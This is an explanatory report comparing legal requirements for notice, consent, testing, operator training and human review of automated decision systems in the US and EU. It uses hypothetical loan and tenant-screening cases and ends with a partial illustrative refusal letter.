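# Four common requirements for AI systems: notice and consent, independent testing, operator training and meaningful human review

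## What are the four requirements, and where did they come from?

Notice and consent, independent testing, operator training and meaningful human review are four safeguards that companies and lawmakers often propose together for artificial intelligence (AI) systems that affect people's lives. They matter most for consequential decisions, which give or deny someone something important, such as a job, a loan, housing, medical care or liberty. The set took shape in the United States between 2018 and 2020, during a debate about facial recognition, and later laws applied parts of it to other kinds of software.

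### One loan application

In a hypothetical case, a software company (the developer) builds a program that scores loan applicants from 0 to 100 based on their income, debts and repayment history. A bank (the deployer) buys the program and refuses applicants who score under 60. A loan officer at the bank (the operator) sees each score and sends out the decision. The bank turns down an applicant (the affected person) who scores 52.

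Notice means telling people that a deployer is using or has used an AI system on them, and how. Consent is a person's agreement to that use. She may give it expressly, such as by ticking a box, or the law may infer it from her conduct. Both address the problem of people not knowing that an AI system is being used on them. If an applicant does not know that a program scored her, she has no reason to ask what data it used, and she will not find out that one of the debts in her file belongs to a stranger with the same name.

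In independent testing, a body that neither built nor uses a system examines it for faults. For example, a lending program might score self-employed people too low because the developer's data contained few of them. A tester can see this by running thousands of files through the program. An applicant cannot see it from her own refusal, and the loan officer, who handles one file at a time, probably cannot either.

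Operator training teaches the people who run a system, or act on its output, what it can and cannot do. It helps keep them from misreading the output. For example, a score of 52 might mean that an applicant ranks above 52 percent of past borrowers. A loan officer who reads it as a 52 percent chance of repayment will misjudge that applicant and every other one.

Meaningful human review is review by a trained person who examines the case and has the authority to change the outcome. It is meant to catch errors that would otherwise go uncorrected. For example, a reviewer might open the file of a rejected loan applicant, notice that a debt listed there belongs to someone else, and approve the loan. Departing from the system's output in this way is called an override. The word "meaningful" excludes cases where a person signs off on a score without opening the file.

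The main threat to this last safeguard is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Research summarised in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that people in fields such as aviation both overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag and act on its incorrect advice. There is also evidence of automation bias in work with AI, including medical diagnosis, though its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. At the bank, it might lead the officer to skim past the stranger's debt because the program raised no warning, or to notice the debt and trust the score anyway.

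### Microsoft's proposals of 2018

The four requirements began as a list of questions. In the summer of 2018 Microsoft, which sells facial recognition, faced criticism over a contract with the US immigration enforcement agency ICE. The company replied that the contract covered email, calendars and similar office work, and that governments should regulate facial recognition. In *Facial recognition technology* (2018), a blog post that July, Microsoft listed eight issues for lawmakers to consider. These included whether shops should have to post visible notice, whether and when companies should need prior consent, whether there should be minimum levels of accuracy, and whether police use should require human oversight. The company also warned that businesses might use facial recognition to decide on credit, jobs or purchases with no human involved.

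By December Microsoft had turned the questions into proposals for legislation. Its president, Brad Smith, presented them in a speech at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, and the company set them out in a second post, *Facial recognition*.

On notice and consent, Microsoft wanted the law to require any business that identifies consumers by their faces to display a conspicuous notice. Consumers who then walked in, or kept using a website with such a notice, would count as having consented. Microsoft said people could "vote with their feet" and shop elsewhere. It conceded that consumer groups would want more and that European law already required more, but argued for taking one quick step and learning from it. Under this scheme, consent adds very little to notice, because everyone who walks past the sign is treated as having agreed, whether or not they read it, and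 anyone who objects has to find another shop.

On testing, Microsoft asked that companies offering facial recognition over the internet provide an application programming interface (API), which lets other people's software send images to the system and get results back. Outside testers could use it to measure accuracy and bias and publish what they found. Microsoft argued that buyers cannot choose the fairer product if nobody can compare products. Some academic tests had left out market leaders, and some vendors had rejected and criticized advocacy groups' tests. Open comparison also served Microsoft's own interests. Its algorithms had just ranked at or near the top of 127 in an evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, so it had less to lose than weaker rivals.

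Microsoft proposed that the law require "qualified people" to review facial recognition results before any final decision in "consequential use cases". This broad category covered uses that could cause bodily or emotional harm, affect human rights, or intrude on personal freedom or privacy.

These legal demands did not include operator training, although Microsoft promised training materials for its customers. The company also adopted six principles for its own business, which were softer than the laws it was proposing. Under one principle, for example, Microsoft promised only to "encourage" private customers to give notice and secure consent.

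### From shops to government agencies

Legislators in Washington, Microsoft's home state, took up the proposals within months. Section 14 of a 2019 privacy bill, the Washington State Legislature's *SSB 5376*, applied to private companies and followed the December post closely. It required vendors to explain their technology "in terms that customers and consumers can understand". It also included the interface for testers and human review before decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and it treated entering a building with a conspicuous sign as consent. The attorney general could seek up to $2,500 for each violation, or $7,500 for an intentional one. The 2019 versions of the privacy bill narrowly failed, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *It's Raining Privacy Bills* (2020), and the next year's version made affirmative consent the default instead.

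An earlier bill that Congress did not pass, the U.S. Senate's *Commercial Facial Recognition Privacy Act of 2019* (2019), would have required "individual, voluntary, and explicit" consent. A company could not have refused service to someone who withheld it unless the service needed facial recognition to work. The bill made a large exception for shops using the technology against theft or fraud, which would not have needed consent at all. It included the testing interface and meaningful human review but, again, not operator training. Microsoft supported the bill immediately, as Smart Cities Dive (2019) reported, even though its consent rule was much stricter than the company's own.

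Washington did pass a law for government agencies. Governor Jay Inslee signed SB 6280 on March 31, 2020, and it took effect on July 1, 2021. Its sponsor, Senator Joe Nguyen, was also a Microsoft employee, as the company acknowledged in *Finally, progress on regulating facial recognition*. The final votes were 53 to 43 in the House and 27 to 21 in the Senate, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report ESSB 6280* (2020). The law covers state and local agencies that use facial recognition to identify, verify or track people. It doesn't cover the bank in the loan case, which is a private company and scores repayment histories instead of using facial recognition.

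### What Washington's law requires

In Washington State, an agency that wants to use facial recognition must first file a notice of intent with its legislative authority, such as a city council, and state the purpose. It then writes an accountability report. *The good, the bad, and the regulated* (2023), a slide deck from the state's privacy office, lists the report's contents: the product and its vendor, its known limits, the data it takes in, the decisions it will make or support, its rate of false matches, its likely effects on privacy and on protected groups, and how people can complain. If independent measurement puts the error rate above 1 percent, the agency must explain how it will address this. The public can comment on the draft, and the agency must hold at least three community meetings. It publishes the final report at least 90 days before using a new service and updates it every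 two years.

The testing rules divide the work between vendor and agency. The vendor must offer an API or similar channel through which outsiders can test for accuracy and for "unfair performance differences" between groups, for instance by skin tone, sex, age or disability. If a test finds material differences between groups, the vendor has 90 days from receiving the results to develop and implement a plan to reduce them. Testers must share their methods and data in enough detail for the vendor to reproduce the result. The vendor need not reveal proprietary data or expose itself to cyberattack. The rules allow outside testing but don't require anyone to do it, so the 90-day deadline never applies if nobody tests the system. The agency must separately test the system in operational conditions before using it for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

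The same decisions require meaningful human review. These are decisions about lending, housing, insurance, education, criminal justice, employment, health care and basic necessities such as food and water, along with any others that affect civil rights. The reviewer must have appropriate training and the authority to change the decision.

Operator training, which was absent from the earlier proposals, becomes a legal duty here. Agencies must periodically train everyone who operates the system or handles personal data from it. The training must cover what the system can and cannot do, how to interpret and act on its output, and the human review requirement. Microsoft explained the addition by saying that review "naturally requires well-trained personnel". A reviewer who cannot interpret a match has little basis for rejecting it.

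The law requires public notice but not individual consent. For example, in a one-page letter of August 2023, *Notice of Intent to explore biometric capabilities to benefit Washington residents*, the state's chief information officer, William Kehoe (2023), announced that the state's technology agency was looking into new ways for residents to log in to public services, possibly with optional facial recognition or voiceprints. The agency posts notices like this on its website. A resident who reads one learns that the state may buy a system, but not whether an official has used one to scan her face. Under the law, only criminal defendants get individual notice, which they receive before trial.

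Consent probably disappeared because the focus moved from shops to government. A shopper who objects to the sign on the door can go to a competitor, but someone who needs food assistance can't choose another government. An older Washington statute fills part of the gap by requiring state agencies to give notice and get recorded consent before they collect a biometric identifier, such as a scan of face geometry. But the statute's definition excludes information derived from photographs, and its consent rule exempts general police agencies, which leaves out much of what facial recognition is used for.

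Biometric Update's *Washington State restricts facial recognition use with passage of Microsoft backed law* reports that the state's association of sheriffs and police chiefs and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) both opposed the law, for essentially opposite reasons. The ACLU of Washington wanted a moratorium so that affected communities could decide whether agencies should use the technology at all. It objected that no regulator had to approve the accountability reports and that nothing would happen to an agency that ignored the law. It also thought human review was too weak to justify letting agencies use facial recognition to help deny people housing or food, since reviewers have their own biases and tend to defer to computers. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine also noted, in *Washington Enacts First-in-the-Nation State Law...* (2020), that a system already under contract in July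 2021 needed no accountability report until the agency renewed or extended the contract.

### Three levels of evidence

The ACLU's complaint about enforcement is that agencies may not do what the law requires, while its complaint about automation bias is that they may follow the law to the letter and still decide exactly as before. Evidence about the four requirements divides along similar lines into three levels: compliance (whether people followed the rule), changed conduct (whether anyone then acted differently), and reduced harm (whether fewer people ended up worse off).

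An example with invented numbers shows how the bank could comply fully with a human review requirement without changing any outcome. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, the program's scores lead to 200 refusals, and 20 of the people refused would have repaid. The bank then has loan officers review and sign off on every refusal. If the officers confirm all 200, the same 20 people still go without loans they should have had.

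If the officers override 30 of the refusals, an auditor would see that review affects outcomes and might call it meaningful. Whether it reduces harm depends on which 30 they pick, which the 15 percent override rate does not show. Skilled officers might find 15 of the 20 good borrowers, leaving 5 wrongly refused. Officers who picked at random would find about 3, leaving 17 wrongly refused, and would also lend to about 27 people who cannot repay, some of whom will be worse off as a result.

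The other requirements can also be met without achieving their purpose. The bank can put a notice on its application form that nobody reads, or applicants can read it and go to another bank that uses the same program. Officers can pass a training course and still treat a score of 52 as a probability, or become so suspicious of the program that they override its sound scores along with its bad ones. An outside test might show that the program approves men more often than equally creditworthy women. The developer might respond by lowering men's scores, which would close the gap without getting any more women loans.

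Reduced harm is also the hardest of the three to measure. The bank can count its notices, training certificates and overrides, but it can't tell how many of the people it refused would have repaid a loan, because they never got one. If wrongful refusals fell in the same month that the bank lowered its cut-off from 60 to 50, it could not tell whether the new review had helped unless it had similar branches without the review for comparison.

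## Which decisions and systems trigger the requirements?

The four requirements apply only when a law covers the organisation, the technology and the kind of decision. Most laws also set a threshold for how much of the decision the machine makes. Under Article 22 of the EU's main privacy law, the decision has to be "solely" automated. California's rules apply where software replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, and Colorado's apply where it "materially influences" a decision. The EU's AI Act instead lists high-risk uses and applies its rules to systems built for them, however many people take part in the decision.

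A hypothetical case shows the difference. A company that rents out flats licenses software that scores applicants from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to pay the rent, based on their income, debts and payment history. One applicant scores 41. A clerk glances at the score and signs the refusal without opening the applicant's file. The clerk has the authority to accept her, but has never accepted anyone who scored under 60.

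### "Solely" automated decisions in the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article isn't limited to particular sectors, so it can cover a refusal to rent someone a flat as well as a refused loan. It permits such decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them, or when the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

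Article 22 applies to the landlord's refusal even though a clerk signed it. European data protection authorities said in guidelines of February 2018 that an organisation cannot avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement". Spain's regulator, the AEPD, quotes the guidelines in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. Under the guidelines, if someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any influence on the result, the decision is still "solely" automated. Oversight counts only when the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. The clerk has the authority but looks only at the score, so the signature does not count as oversight.

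Organisations can easily misjudge this. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, applied a similar test to automated recruitment tools. Its *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers thought their tools only supported decisions, mainly because they believed a person was meaningfully involved. The evidence the ICO saw indicated that employers were in practice using the tools to make solely automated decisions. The landlord might likewise sincerely believe that the clerk is meaningfully involved.

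In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice extended Article 22 further by holding that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score, and the bureau would not reveal how it had weighted the applicant's data. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. But the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

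Its main reason was that applicants would otherwise be left without protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the bureau would not have to give the applicant an explanation under these rules, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how the bureau had produced the score. By the same reasoning, a bureau would be making automated decisions if a landlord bought its scores and refused nearly everyone below 60. The judgment sets no percentage for "strongly", so it is less clear whether this would still be true if the clerk read the files and accepted, say, a third of the low scorers.

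### California's "substantially replace" test

The California Privacy Protection Agency first planned much broader rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) than it adopted. Its *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) also applied to technology that would "substantially facilitate" human decisions, for example by producing a score that a reviewer uses as a primary factor. The proposal would have covered the landlord even if the clerk read every file.

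The agency later dropped the phrase. Its final definition, quoted in the law firm Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, covers technology that processes personal information and uses computation to "replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making. "Substantially replace" means using the output to make a decision "without human involvement".

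Sufficient human involvement can therefore take a tool out of the rules completely, which spares the organisation the ADMT compliance work, as the National Law Review points out. Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* (2026) that the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, must analyse it along with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision on that basis. The clerk didn't open the file, so the review doesn't meet this definition and the rules apply to the refusal.

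However, the rules exempt any business that has less than about $28 million in annual revenue, handles the personal information of fewer than 100,000 consumers or households a year, and earns no more than half its revenue from selling or sharing such information. A family firm renting out 40 flats would probably meet all three conditions. California's privacy statute also exempts much of the activity that federal credit-reporting law already regulates, so a score bought from a tenant-screening bureau may fall outside the rules even if no clerk is involved.

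The rules cover decisions to provide or deny financial services, housing, education, employment and health care. Businesses must comply from January 1, 2027.

### Colorado's "materially influence" test

Colorado's law takes effect on the same day. It replaces SB 24-205, a broad AI Act that the state enacted in May 2024. LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026) reports that the earlier act required risk management programs, annual impact assessments and reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. According to Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*, legislators delayed that act's start from February to June 2026 but could not agree on amendments, and a working group began drafting a replacement in the fall of 2025.

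The federal government also opposed the Act. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump singled it out as "excessive State regulation", according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). In April 2026, Elon Musk's xAI sued to overturn the Act, and the US Justice Department intervened on xAI's side.

Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026, before the old Act took effect. The House passed it 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The new law drops the impact assessments and the duty of care. It keeps notice and human review, requires training for the reviewers, and does not require independent testing. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's pending suit could delay the start, but in late November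 Zweifel-Keegan still gave the start date as January 1, 2027.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines "materially influence" to mean that the software's output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome, for example by scoring, ranking or recommending. The law covers decisions about residential leases, so it applies to the refused tenant. It would probably still apply if the clerk spent half an hour on her file, provided the score contributed to the result. It is less clear whether the law applies if the clerk reads the file first, decides to refuse, and then finds that the score supports refusal. The attorney general may adopt rules that clarify "materially influence" with examples and presumptions.

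Colorado has no size threshold, and nonprofits have to comply too. Its exemptions mostly go by sector:

- Insurers that are subject to an existing state law on their algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business.
- Health-care organisations under the federal privacy law HIPAA are largely exempt, except when they make employment decisions. They must still give patients a general notice that they use such technology.
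- The main duties do not apply to medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration oversees.
- Advertising, cybersecurity and fraud prevention do not count as consequential decisions.

Colorado's law applies to lenders, but they can use the notice they already send under federal credit law if it contains everything Colorado requires. Neither Colorado's list nor California's includes policing or sentencing.

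### The EU AI Act's list of uses

The AI Act classifies a system by the use its developer intends. High-risk systems include certain regulated products and their safety components. They also include systems intended for specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and democratic processes.

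In May 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published its interpretation of these categories in *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Commission holds that human involvement "has no effect on the classification" of a system. Involving a clerk does not change what the software is for. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be odd if that oversight kept a system from being classified as high-risk.

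The tenant score falls under the entry for credit scoring. The Commission describes creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to meet payment obligations, and treats a credit score used to decide access to housing as high-risk. The classification depends on what the score measures, so a private landlord's score that predicted only noise complaints would probably not be a credit score, even if it kept just as many people out of flats.

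A developer can still exempt a system on the list if its task is minor. The Act gives four grounds:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting forms into folders.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, and does not replace or influence them without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing documents.

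The developer judges this for itself, but must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. None of the grounds applies if the system profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or economic situation. The tenant score does this, so its developer cannot use the exemption.

The list omits some consequential systems. The credit entry excludes fraud detection and does not cover scores for companies. The insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, but not for car or home insurance. It also omits software that checks whether a health insurance claim is valid.

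The system must also count as AI, which under the Act means inferring from its input how to produce an output. A points table written by the landlord's staff that adds 20 points for a steady job and subtracts 10 for a late payment would probably not qualify. The California Privacy Protection Agency, by contrast, removed references to AI from its regulations, which apply regardless of the technology. Colorado is in between, since it excludes spreadsheets that need human analysis and use no machine learning.

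The high-risk duties have not started yet. An amendment postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and to August 2, 2028 for regulated products. The amendment entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Bauer's *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026).

A listed system already in use before December 2, 2027 stays outside the Act unless its design changes significantly, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's briefing *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026). Systems that public authorities use must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design stays the same. A private landlord who installed the scoring software in November 2027 and never significantly changed its design might never have to comply.

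### General-purpose chatbots

The landlord might paste applications into a general-purpose chatbot instead of using the specialised software. The European Commission would classify a chatbot as high-risk if its developer presents it as suitable for a wide range of purposes and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the developer's marketing promotes those uses. If the developer has properly excluded high-risk uses, a landlord who repurposes the chatbot to score tenants can take on the developer's legal duties.

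Colorado exempts chatbots that give consumers information, but only if nobody intends to use them for consequential decisions and a usage policy forbids it. The landlord's plan would therefore probably bring the chatbot under the law.

### US federal agencies

The White House Office of Management and Budget set the rules for the US government's own AI in April 2025, in memorandum M-25-21. An agency's AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety, or access to housing and credit. The AI can qualify with or without human oversight.

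Under the memorandum, agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices for high-impact systems. These practices include testing before use, operator training, human oversight and a way to appeal. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual practices.

The federal rules do not cover private landlords. If a federal agency ran the housing and its clerk signed refusals after a glance, the score would clearly be the principal basis for its decisions. If the clerk worked through each file and treated the score as one item among many, the agency could argue that the score was not the principal basis. The federal test is therefore harder to meet than Colorado's, where the score's role only has to be more than trivial.

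### What adding a person changes

Suppose the landlord now trains the clerk to interpret the scores and allows half an hour for each file. The table compares this longer review with the original glance.

| Rule | Clerk glances and signs | Clerk examines the whole file | Start of duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Applies | Probably does not apply | Already in force |
| California ADMT rules | Apply if the landlord is large enough | Do not apply | January 1, 2027 |
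| Colorado SB 26-189 | Applies | Applies if the score still affects the result | January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act | High-risk | High-risk | December 2, 2027 |
| US memorandum M-25-21 (if a federal agency is the landlord) | Applies | Depends on the weight of the score | April 2026 |

In California, a landlord who has a clerk spend half an hour reviewing an application doesn't have to tell the applicant about the screening software or let them opt out. This exemption is arguably reasonable because the applicant already gets a careful human decision, and landlords would have less reason to pay for the clerk's time if they had to send the notices anyway.

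The landlord judges whether its own review is good enough, and she cannot check that judgment. If it decides the review is good enough, these rules do not require it to mention the software. It also has a strong incentive to judge itself generously, because spending half an hour on each of 200 applications a month takes 100 hours, while glancing at each for ten seconds takes about 33 minutes in total. The employers in the ICO's findings had made the same kind of judgment about themselves, and the regulator's evidence suggested they were wrong.

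Under Colorado's law and the AI Act, a landlord who wants to be outside the rules has to change what the software does. Having a clerk review its output more carefully is not enough. The landlord could stop using a score and switch to a program that only gathers each applicant's documents and lists her income and debts. Colorado's law excludes tools that organise information for human review without producing a score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the outcome.

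The European Commission would exempt comparable tools, such as one that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on health benefits, provided the official must review the relevant information before deciding. The official's role helps to show that the software's task is minor, but the Commission says a developer cannot exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". A developer also cannot avoid the requirements by splitting a scoring product into harmless-looking modules, because the Commission would treat them as one system if their joint output materially influences the decision.

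## What must people be told, and what counts as consent?

A law that covers a decision may require any of five things: an entry in a public register, a notice before the decision, a notice after an adverse decision, an opt-out, or consent. People often confuse these requirements, although they differ in who must act and when.

| Measure | Who acts | When | What the text must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
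| Public register or report | The developer or a public agency | Before the system goes into use | The system's purpose, its maker and the data it uses |
| Notice before use | The deployer | Before the decision | The fact that the deployer uses such a system, and how to learn more |
| Notice after an adverse decision | The deployer | Within 30 days in Colorado | The decision, the system's part in it, and the person's rights |
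| Opt-out | The affected person, if she objects | Usually before the decision | How to opt out, and how the deployer would then decide |
| Consent | The deployer asks and the person agrees | Before the deployer collects the data or uses the system | What she is agreeing to |

An opt-out and a consent rule both give people a choice. If someone does nothing, the software scores her under an opt-out but normally may not under a consent rule.

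A public register mostly serves journalists, researchers and elected officials. Examples include Washington's accountability reports on facial recognition and the EU AI Act's database. Developers must enter most of the high-risk systems on the Act's list before putting them on the market, and public bodies must register their use of these systems. Entries on policing and migration go into a non-public section. Private deployers generally don't have to register, so a rejected tenant could look up a scoring product but could not find out whether her landlord had bought it.

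### Notice before the decision

California requires a detailed notice at or before the point where a business collects the personal information that it plans to process. Suppose a large retailer there uses software to reject job applicants with no person involved. According to Zweifel-Keegan, its notice must cover:

- which categories of personal information affect the output
- what type of output the software produces, and how the retailer uses it
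- whether the output is the only factor in the decision, and what part any human plays
- how to opt out, and how the retailer would decide about someone who does
- how to get access to information about the software
- the ban on retaliating against people who use these rights

The notice must also explain the software's purpose, as the law firm Fisher Phillips points out. If an exception to the opt-out applies, the notice must explain how to appeal to a human reviewer instead.

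The Colorado General Assembly requires much less at this stage. Notice that the deployer used or will use the technology must be "clear and conspicuous" and include instructions for getting more information. A prominent public notice close to the transaction is enough. A bank could probably comply with a line above the "submit" button on its loan form: "We use an automated system to help decide applications. Select here to learn more."

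An applicant in California can therefore learn before she applies that the software uses, say, gaps in her work history, while an applicant in Colorado learns only that software is involved. After a refusal, the Colorado applicant is in some ways better off, because she receives an explanation without asking. The California applicant has to ask for the software's output about her and an account of how the business used it.

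### Notice after an adverse decision

Colorado's duty to explain applies when a deployer denies, ends or materially reduces someone's access to a service or opportunity. It also applies when the deployer offers someone materially worse terms than similar people get, if those terms are likely to limit access, such as a much larger security deposit on a flat. Within 30 days the deployer must send the person a plain-language description of the decision and the software's role in it. The deployer must also explain the person's rights and give them a simple way to find out the software's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data used.

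The statute leaves the details to the attorney general, who must adopt rules by January 1, 2027. The Colorado Department of Law's August 2026 draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, would require a much more specific explanation. A bank could not cite only its "internal standards or policies", but it could cite the applicant's credit score and length of employment. If a score was a principal reason for the refusal, the bank would have to disclose the score and identify the data behind it. It would also have to describe what any human reviewer did and name any factor that led to automatic denial. A deployer that cannot explain how the software influenced the decision would break the law, so it would be risky to buy a system whose developer cannot explain its scores.

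In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected to parts of this on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The comments responded to a revised draft of October 6, which still required deployers to name their data sources, including those that had supplied a data broker. The Chamber called this infeasible for companies with many vendors and wanted deployers to disclose only categories, such as "consumer reporting agencies". It also argued that applicants who see their final scores could use them to work out a model's logic and commit fraud.

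The objection about distant sources has some force, because a bank that buys a credit file may not know which shop or court supplied each entry. But an applicant whose file contains a stranger's debt needs to know which bureau to write to, and a category of source is not enough for that. The Chamber's fallback proposal, to name only the source that supplied the deployer directly, would give her the bureau's name. The worry about scores is harder to assess, because one person's score reveals little about a model, but a fraudster who submitted hundreds of slightly different applications could learn more.

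Under the August draft, lenders that reuse the refusal notices they send under the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Fair Credit Reporting Act would have had to add only the process for requesting more information and the explanation of rights. A rejected borrower might therefore have learned why the bank refused her without learning what part the software played.

### The right to correct data

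In Colorado, a person who has had an adverse outcome can ask for the personal data used in the decision and have factual errors corrected. The right does not cover opinions, predictions, scores or "protected evaluations". In the loan case from the start of this report, the applicant could have the bank remove the stranger's debt from her data, but she could not demand that it change her score of 52 just because she thinks she is a better risk.

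This distinction is sensible because whether the debt is hers is a matter of fact, while a score is a prediction. But the statute does not expressly require the bank to run the program again after correcting the data, even though without the debt the program might have scored her 64, above the bank's cut-off of 60. To reopen the decision, she has to use a separate right to human review and reconsideration, which applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

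She may also have to wait, because the August draft gives a business ten days to acknowledge such a request and 45 days to resolve it. The American Financial Services Association (2026), a lenders' trade group, welcomed this timetable. Someone who needs a car loan to start a job next week could lose the job before the business makes the correction.

If the bank ignores her request, she cannot sue under this law. Only the attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, if the attorney general considers a violation fixable, the business generally gets 60 days to fix it before enforcement begins.

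### Opt-outs

California requires a business to offer either an opt-out before the decision or an appeal afterwards to a human with authority to overturn it. A company that wants its software to score everyone can therefore offer only the appeal. Some uses are exempt from this requirement, including software that a business uses solely to assess applicants' ability to perform in a job or course, provided it works for that purpose and does not discriminate unlawfully. Many hiring tools might fit that description, so job applicants may often receive a long notice and no opt-out.

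Colorado has no opt-out. An applicant who dislikes the notice on the loan form can apply elsewhere, or apply anyway and ask for human review if the bank refuses her. European regulators read Article 22 of the GDPR as a ban on solely automated decisions, with exceptions, so people do not have to object first.

### What the EU requires people to be told

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems that people talk to and for those used to judge them. Since August 2026, developers of chatbots and similar systems have had to design them so that people are told, by their first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. An applicant who only asks a bank's chatbot about opening hours is still entitled to know that it is a chatbot.

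Deployers of systems on the high-risk list will have to inform people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them. This duty, which matters more for consequential decisions, will apply from December 2027 with the other high-risk rules. Employers will also have to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Someone who suffers a significant adverse decision can request a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but deployers don't have to send one with each refusal, which Colorado requires.

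The GDPR already requires more than this for decisions that fall under Article 22. When an organisation collects someone's data, it must tell them that it makes automated decisions, give them meaningful information about the logic involved, and explain the likely consequences for them.

### Three standards of consent

The weakest standard infers consent from conduct, as Microsoft's 2018 proposal did for shoppers who walked past a sign about facial recognition.

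The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), passed in 2008, requires private companies to get a person's written release before collecting fingerprints, voiceprints, retina or iris scans, or scans of hand or face geometry. The release can be an electronic signature. The company must first tell the person in writing that it is collecting the data, for what purpose and for how long. It must also publish a policy on how long it keeps the data and when it destroys them.

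Unlike Colorado's law, BIPA lets individuals sue, and they do not have to prove any injury beyond the violation. They can recover $1,000 if the violation was negligent or $5,000 if it was intentional or reckless. The Illinois Supreme Court held that every scan was a separate violation, but in 2024 the state limited each person to one recovery for repeated scans by the same method. The act exempts government agencies, contractors working for them, and financial institutions covered by federal financial privacy law, including most banks.

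The GDPR sets the strictest standard. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and people must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. Silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count. An organisation that relies on consent to identify people by their faces, or to make solely automated decisions about them, needs explicit consent, such as a signed statement. The requirement that consent be freely given matters most, because it rules out consent from anyone who would suffer for refusing.

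### Who could refuse?

An employer might scan a job applicant's face during a video interview. If a notice on the careers page is enough, she consents by applying and can refuse only by giving up her chance at the job. BIPA would require the employer to explain the scan and get her signature, but the act doesn't stop it from rejecting her if she won't sign. The act's definition of a written release even includes one that an employee signs "as a condition of employment". Under the GDPR, the employer could rely on her consent only if she could choose an ordinary interview and be no worse off. European regulators doubt that consent in employment is usually freely given, because employers have so much more power.

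A supermarket might compare every shopper's face with a list of suspected shoplifters. A sign at the door lets shoppers go elsewhere, but only if there is a nearby shop that doesn't do the same. Under BIPA, the supermarket would need a written release from everyone before scanning them, which is hardly practical at a busy entrance. It could not scan people who refused, but the act would not require it to let them in. Under the GDPR, walking in would not count as explicit consent, and for consent to be valid, the supermarket would have to admit people who refused. Shoplifters would refuse too, so consent would be useless for this purpose. The supermarket would have to find another legal basis or stop scanning.

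A benefits claimant has the least choice if an agency requires a face scan before it will pay her, because no other agency can pay the benefit. Consent inferred from a sign or a login page therefore means little. BIPA does not apply to the agency or to a contractor running the scans for it. The GDPR presumes that consent to a public authority is rarely free. Her consent could be valid if she could instead show her passport at a counter and receive the same payment just as quickly. The agency does not need her consent if it can rely on a law that authorises the scan.

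Only the GDPR's standard, of the three, protects people who refuse consent from being denied what they were seeking, because consent is invalid under it if they had no real choice. The drawback is that an organisation with another legal basis can proceed without asking them.

### A model notice for a rejected loan applicant

The sample letter below uses invented names and figures. It is meant to meet Colorado's statutory duties after an adverse outcome, and it includes the specific reasons and the score that the August draft would require. The bank would have to add the statements that federal credit law requires before using it as the federal notice as well.

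> **Illustration only**
>
> **Sent by email and post on March 3, 2027**
>
> On March 1, 2027, Example Bank refused your application for a personal loan of $10,000.
>
> **How we decided.** An automated system predicted how likely you are to repay and gave your application a score of 52 out of 100. We automatically refuse applications that score under 60. A loan officer saw the score but did not examine your file.
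>
> **Main reasons.** Example Credit Bureau reported that you owe $14,300, including $6,200 to Example Furniture, and that you made two late payments in 2026. The system based the score on these records and on the income you gave in your application.
>
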